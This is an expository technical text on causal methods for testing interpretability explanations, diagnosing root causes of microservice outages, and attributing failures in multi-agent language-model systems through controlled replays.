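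The metric takes the map as given, so it doesn't prevent someone from choosing a contrived one. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their restrictions on maps and their disturbance tests only reduce this problem. All their simple models are deterministic, and the only transformer in the benchmark is compiled. The metric has not yet been shown to work on trained networks, where nobody knows the right explanation.

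### How many interventions are enough

Suppose an explanation is wrong in a fraction p of random interventions. The chance that n independent interventions all miss the error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, we need

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p. An error that appears in 10% of cases takes about 30 interventions to detect, and one that appears in 1% takes about 300. In most of the benchmark, 30 interventions were enough to recognize a broken explanation. But 30 interventions have a 74% chance of missing an error that appears in 1% of cases.

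By the same formula, if we have run 300 random interventions without a mismatch, we can be 95% confident only that the explanation fails for less than about 1% of such interventions.

Méloux and colleagues checked the scaling with compiled transformers that rank 2 to 15 tokens. The wrong explanation gives the first token the highest rank whenever it should have the lowest. With ℓ tokens in random order, this happens with probability 1/ℓ. They calculated that detecting the error should take about 2.5ℓ interventions, and their measurements closely matched this. Our rule gives 3ℓ, but it is accurate only when errors are rare. The exact formula gives 2.2ℓ for two tokens and 2.9ℓ for fifteen.

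The number of random interventions needed to detect an error depends on how rare the error is, not on the size of the network. However, errors can be rarer in larger networks. If a hidden backup acts only when 20 separate switches are all on, random settings will activate it about once in a million trials, and we would need about three million interventions to be confident of detecting it. It is better to test a suspected backup directly.

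### Choosing tests after seeing some results

These calculations assume that we fix the number and kind of tests in advance. In practice, researchers look at the results as they come in, stop when they look good enough, or run more tests like the ones that failed. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* provides error limits that remain valid when researchers do any of this.

It uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so we can check the results repeatedly, stop at any point and trust the current interval. After 2,000 tests, the simplest version extends 7 percentage points on either side of the estimate, compared with 3 points for an ordinary interval of the same type, which is valid only if we look once.

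In a second version, an imaginary gambler bets against each possible true value. The gambler makes money if the results keep differing from that value, and we rule the value out once the gambler's money has grown twentyfold. This version gives narrow intervals when the results vary little. It took 102 tests, compared with 1,875 for the simplest version, to establish that restoring a set of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 recovers at least 90% of the model's normal preference for the right name.

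Choosing tests in response to failures also biases the measured failure rate. Suppose an explanation always fails on one kind of intervention, which makes up 10% of the planned tests, and never fails on the rest. After seeing some failures, a researcher runs this kind half of the time. About 50% of the tests now fail, although the failure rate under the original plan is 10%. Weighting each test by its planned probability divided by its actual probability corrects the bias. Each test of the failing kind then counts as 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 of a test, and 0.5 × 0.2 gives the original 10%.

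The method still draws some tests from the original plan, which keeps the weights small. If 70% of the tests come from the plan, no weight can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The researcher also has to choose each test before seeing its result.

Adaptive testing, which aims new tests at earlier failures, remained valid but didn't save time. In one comparison, a simplified image classifier matched the original about 55% of the time. Showing that the figure was below 70% took a median of 88 random tests or 118 adaptive ones. For a classifier that matched about 92% of the time, showing that the figure was at least 90% took a median of 1,217 random tests or 3,800 adaptive ones. Each median comes from only five runs, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

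The choice of interventions can matter far more than the width of the interval. Another simplified classifier kept half of the units in one layer. It matched the original 98% of the time when the researcher swapped each unit's value with a probability of 10%, but only 56% of the time when the probability was 50%. Both figures are correct, so a report of how well an explanation matches a machine has to include how the interventions were drawn. Even then, a narrow interval doesn't show that the map is reasonable, because a contrived map for an untrained network could have one too.

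## Finding the cause of a failure in a running system

Testing an explanation with hundreds of interventions requires a machine we can run as often as we like. After an outage, an operator usually has only one failure to study, and the logs may not include the relevant quantity. Experiments are risky while customers depend on the system. The system also changes during the investigation, as engineers release new code and autoscalers add and remove servers.

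### The slowest service may be healthy

Many cloud applications consist of *microservices*, small programs that send each other requests. Each one reports several *metrics*, such as response time, memory use and error rate. *Root cause analysis* is the search for the service whose own mechanism changed, as opposed to those that merely received abnormal inputs. A typical causal method has four steps:

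1. Collect metrics from before and during the failure.
2. Draw the causal graph from records of which service calls which, or learn it from the metrics.
3. Check whether each variable still follows its normal rule, given the current values of its direct causes.
4. Rank the variables by how far they depart from their rules.

Suppose a web page calls an orders service twice, and each call makes 20 database queries, one after another. Then the page becomes slow. All times are in milliseconds.

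| Service | Normal rule | Normal time | Time in the failure | Time the rule predicts in the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 10 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Orders | 50 + 20 × database | 250 | 350 | 350 |
| Web page | 100 + 2 × orders | 600 | 800 | 800 |

Only the database departs from its rule. The web page is the slowest service and has slowed down the most, but it takes exactly as long as it should when the orders service takes 350 milliseconds.

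Measuring each slowdown against the service's normal variation doesn't help. *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (Pham, 2026) shows that if the calls vary independently, a service that makes k calls in a row is √k times as many standard deviations above normal as the service it calls. Suppose the time for one query has a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds and nothing else varies. The database is then 2.5 standard deviations above normal, orders 11 and the web page 16, so ranking by deviation puts the database last, even though it is the faulty service.

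### How well the methods work

*Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference* (Pham, Ha and Zhang, 2024) used a framework called RCAEval to test nine causal discovery methods and 21 diagnosis methods.

The discovery methods were tested on simulated metrics with known graphs, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. With default settings, the best score was 0.54 on graphs with 10 variables and 0.38 on graphs with 50. Ignoring the direction of the arrows raised the best scores to 0.76 and 0.48. Discovery algorithms had similar trouble in the causal chambers, which are much smaller than most cloud applications.

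To test the diagnosis methods, Pham and colleagues also injected faults into three demonstration applications. The faults were overloaded processors, memory leaks, disk stress, network delays and lost packets. A method's score is the share of failures in which the faulty service is among its top k suspects, averaged over k from 1 to 5. The table shows the published scores averaged over the five faults. In the "60 s late" column, the method received a failure time one minute after the real one.

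| Method | Online Boutique (12 services) | Train Ticket (64 services) | Train Ticket, 60 s late | Seconds per diagnosis, Train Ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.07 | – | – |
| PC with PageRank | 0.30 | 0.10 | – | 130 |
| CausalRCA | 0.82 | 0.25 | – | 1,326 |
| RCD | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 12 |
| CIRCA | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 3,792 |
| NSigma | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| BARO | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.01 |

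PC with PageRank learns a full graph and ranks services by their links in it. Most methods that work this way did little better than random choice. CIRCA checks each metric against its direct causes. It was designed to use a known call graph, but here it had to learn one.

The two best methods, NSigma and BARO, compare each metric during the failure with its earlier values and don't use a graph. If the failure time is set a minute too late, a minute of faulty readings enters the "normal" data and badly distorts the means and standard deviations that NSigma uses. BARO uses medians and quartiles, which a few bad readings hardly change. The choice of faults probably favours both methods, since an overloaded processor shows up directly in the faulty service's metrics.

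Scores on simulated data predicted scores on the applications poorly. CausalRCA scored at most 0.10 on the four simulated data sets but 0.82 on Online Boutique. Scores also varied between simulators. BARO scored 0.87 on data with 50 variables from one simulator and 0.05 on data from another, while RCD scored 0.05 on the first and 0.62 on the second. The second simulator creates faults by changing the probabilities of a variable's values, which need not cause the kind of surge BARO detects.

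### Diagnosis without a graph

Pham's 2026 method, CIE, is meant to avoid blaming a service that is only waiting for another. It divides metrics into *internal* ones, such as processor, memory and disk use, and *external* ones that callers can observe, such as response time and errors. If a failing disk slows a database, the database's disk metrics and response time both become abnormal. An orders service that waits for the database also responds slowly, but its own disk and memory metrics look normal. CIE adds each service's largest internal deviation to its largest external deviation and ranks the services by the total.

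On 735 injected failures in the same three applications, CIE ranked the faulty service first in 68% of cases, compared with 56% for CIRCA and 19% for BARO. A diagnosis typically took 8 milliseconds. Part of the improvement over BARO comes from measuring deviations differently. When CIE used BARO's measure, it ranked the faulty service first in 65% of cases with both kinds of metric, 54% with external metrics alone and 15% with internal metrics alone.

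The division fails when a slow database causes other services to retry their requests, because the retries use up processor time in healthy services. The internal metrics failed to separate faulty from healthy services in about a third of the cases. Pham also chose the default settings using the same failures, so accuracy on new systems may be lower. Waiting for more data made the diagnosis worse, probably because symptoms had more time to spread. With only the first tenth of the data after the failure, CIE was right 81% of the time.

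### When a call graph helps

A call graph limits the search to services that the slow page depends on. In *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions*, Nagalapatti, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on PetShop, a demonstration application with a known call graph. One simple method looks for an abnormal service whose direct causes are all normal. It ranked the faulty service first in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of slowdown.

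In Pham's comparison, a method of this kind was right only 9% of the time, even though it had dependency graphs recorded from the running applications. Having the graph therefore isn't enough to find the cause reliably. We can't attribute the whole gap to the graphs, because the applications and faults differed.

A call graph can also mislead. Two services on the same computer can slow each other down without ever exchanging a request, and a new release can make the graph out of date. The direction of the arrows also depends on the metric. Delays travel from the database to its callers, while extra requests travel from callers to the database. If a bug makes the web page send ten times as many requests, an operator who traces only the delays will blame the database. Still, *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (Pham, 2026) points out that some methods need a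 call graph to diagnose anything.

### Simulating the repair

Engineers often test whether a service is causing a failure by returning only that service to a version or configuration known to be safe. *Sage* (2021) notes that this takes time and that wrong guesses hurt performance, so it uses past data to simulate the repair instead.

The simulation can be wrong because people fit the model to normal operation and then apply it to an extreme event. Suppose database queries slow down from 10 to 100 milliseconds. The rule for orders predicts 50 + 20 × 100 = 2,050 milliseconds, but requests start to queue, and orders takes 3,000. The counterfactual procedure treats the extra 950 as noise specific to this failure, so it predicts that orders would still take 250 + 950 = 1,200 milliseconds with a healthy database. Repairing the database therefore seems not to be enough, and the method wrongly rules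 out the database as the cause.

Nagalapatti and colleagues avoid this by drawing the noise from its normal range. If the noise in orders is normally within 10 milliseconds, the simulated repair brings orders back to between 240 and 260. Their method, IDI, looks for services that satisfy two conditions:

- The service is abnormal, although its direct causes are normal.
- Setting it to a normal value in the model brings the slow page back to normal.

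On PetShop, IDI ranked the faulty service first in 90% of cases for two types of slowdown and 100% for the third. A version that used counterfactual noise scored 70%, 70% and 100%. PetShop has only about two dozen incidents, so a difference of ten percentage points within one type is about one incident. Counterfactual noise can work better when the model also holds during the failure, because it uses information about the specific case. IDI discards this information, so its error can't fall much below the normal noise, however much data it has. IDI can also miss a fault if another one lies on the same path to the slow page.

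Retries create loops, so a method that assumes a graph without loops may fail. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2025) presents a method that allows loops and doesn't require the graph to be known. In effect, the method uses normal data to learn to predict each metric from all the others, then finds which predictions fail in a single abnormal measurement.

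Suppose a bug slows the orders service while the database is healthy. The method's prediction for the orders service fails because the service is slower than the database's response time would explain. Its prediction for the database also fails, because a slow orders service normally means a slow database. The method then drops the database from the shortlist because the database's response time is normal. But if the slow orders service sends retries that slow the database, both stay on the shortlist. In general, the shortlist contains the root cause and any of its direct causes that lie on a causal loop with it.

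The guarantee requires roughly linear effects and a strong fault that leaves the other rules unchanged. With 100 simulated variables, the faster version took under two seconds, while the closest earlier method took more than three hours. It outperformed 18 of the 21 methods on the RCAEval data. But on most of the real data sets, the methods that Schkoda and Janzing compared directly performed about equally well.

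### Which agent made the mistake

The same problem arises with *agents*, which are language models that work in steps, using tools and reading the results. Several agents can work as a team, with one planning, another searching the web and a third checking the answer. An ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent's early bad decision may become visible only many steps later.

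*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 such teams. Three experts read the logs and named the responsible agent and the *decisive error*, a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualified, they chose the earliest. The labeling took 84 hours in total, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels.

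GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once. Its best result for naming the right step was 14.2%, when it read the log one step at a time. Random guessing, averaged in the same way, gives 20.6% for the agent and 11.6% for the step. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy for the step was close to zero.

Newer models still often miss the step that caused a failure. In *ReCast* (2026), three recent models that judged one step at a time found it in 11% to 32% of cases on Who&When and a newer benchmark, TraceElephant.

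The benchmarks of 2026 try to improve the evidence or the labels. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduces TraceElephant, which provides full execution traces and can give credit for a step close to the right one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines the judgments of several annotators instead of requiring a single cause for each failure. Who&When Pro replays recorded runs up to a chosen step and inserts one error, producing 12,326 failures with a known cause. Its labels are more reliable than an expert's reading, though inserted errors may differ from those agents make on their own.

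### Several corrections can each be enough

Suppose a team has to report a city's population in 2020. At step 3, the planner mistakenly asks for the 2010 figure. The researcher finds that figure at step 7, and the checker approves it at step 12. The task would succeed if the planner's request were corrected, or if the checker noticed the wrong year and sent the researcher back. Both mistakes are therefore decisive, and choosing the earliest as the cause is a convention. An engineer might prefer to improve the checker, since it could also catch other planners' mistakes.

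If a correction is allowed to include the right answer, the last step is decisive in almost every failure. A failure may also have no single decisive step. For example, if the planner requests the wrong year and the final agent always misplaces the decimal point, correcting either mistake alone leaves the answer wrong. Finding such pairs requires correcting both steps in the same run.

Zhang and colleagues' definition also adjusts the later steps "to ensure correctness". In a real rerun, the later agents act on their own and can make new mistakes, so an error can meet the definition of decisive even if correcting it rarely saves the task.

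### Replaying the run with one step changed

To find out what a correction does, we have to hold the earlier steps fixed. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, describe a system that does this in four steps:

1. Record every answer from the models and tools during the original run.
2. Restart the team and return the recorded answers up to the suspected step, stopping if any request differs from the original.
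3. Make the correction.
4. Let the models and tools run live from there.

They tested it on 536 failures from three agent systems. Complete reruns reproduced the same failure only 68% of the time, even with the temperature set to zero. Replaying the start of the run raised this to 81%. It didn't reach 100% because the rest of the run was still executed anew.

The best method that restarted the whole task repaired 37 of the 536 failures in up to three attempts, while replaying each failed run with one targeted correction repaired 108. But a single success after a correction doesn't show that the correction caused it, since the live part of the run might have turned out differently anyway.

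Suppose a task succeeds in 20% of replays without any correction, whichever step we replay from. If we try a correction once at each of ten steps, and none has any effect, there is still an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one will appear to work. We therefore need repeated replays with and without each correction. If a correction raises the success rate to 60%, the expected difference is 40 percentage points, with a standard error of about 14 points for 20 replays of each kind and 28 points for five.

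*DoVer* (2025) uses replay to test a model's guesses, based on the log, about which step caused the failure. It edits the suspected step, reruns the system from there, and compares both success and partial progress with the original run. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent choose again at the suspected step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. It uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among steps that interact. Its validation so far relies on synthetic examples with known causes.

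Replays from a saved state can all agree with one another and still differ from the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved the state of a test environment, whose tools failed at random, at 24 points and continued from each one with a fixed script. Five copies of each saved state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and including it removed every difference.

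Comparing copies with each other could not have revealed this fault, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing an unedited replay with the original run and reporting how often the two agree. They found that the differences never changed the final grade in their test, but they didn't measure whether such differences affect agents that run on language models.

An experimenter must also decide whether to change the record of a mistake or the mistake's consequences. Suppose an agent deletes a file at step 5. Removing the deletion from the log changes the information the agent acts on, but the file is still missing. To find the full effect of the deletion, the experimenter has to either start the replay before step 5 or edit the log and restore the file.

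### What a failure report can claim

Logs alone can show what happened, in what order, and what was unusual, but naming a cause requires further assumptions, such as the response-time rules that pointed to the database. Counting how often something occurs in failures can be especially misleading. In a collection of attacks on agents, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of the successful ones arrived through responses from online services, but 84.6% of the labelled test tasks used that route. After adjustment, the odds of success through online services were 1.15 times those through local files (interval 0.63 to 2.02), so the data don't show that either route is more dangerous.

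*A successful repair* shows that the system recovered after a particular change. To conclude that the change caused the recovery, the operator has to rule out other explanations, such as a drop in traffic or the effects of a restart. Even a change that did cause the recovery may not identify the fault. In the web page example, halving the number of queries that orders makes would cut its time to 50 + 10 × 15 = 200 milliseconds, which is faster than before the failure, but the database would still be faulty.

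Investigators can use controlled replays to measure how much a specific correction changes the success rate from a specific point in the run. They should report the number of replays with and without the correction, how often unedited replays matched the original, and which other corrections they tried. This supports a claim such as "correcting the year at step 3 raised the success rate from 20% to 60%". To call step 3 *the* cause, they would also have to show that no correction at another step works as well.
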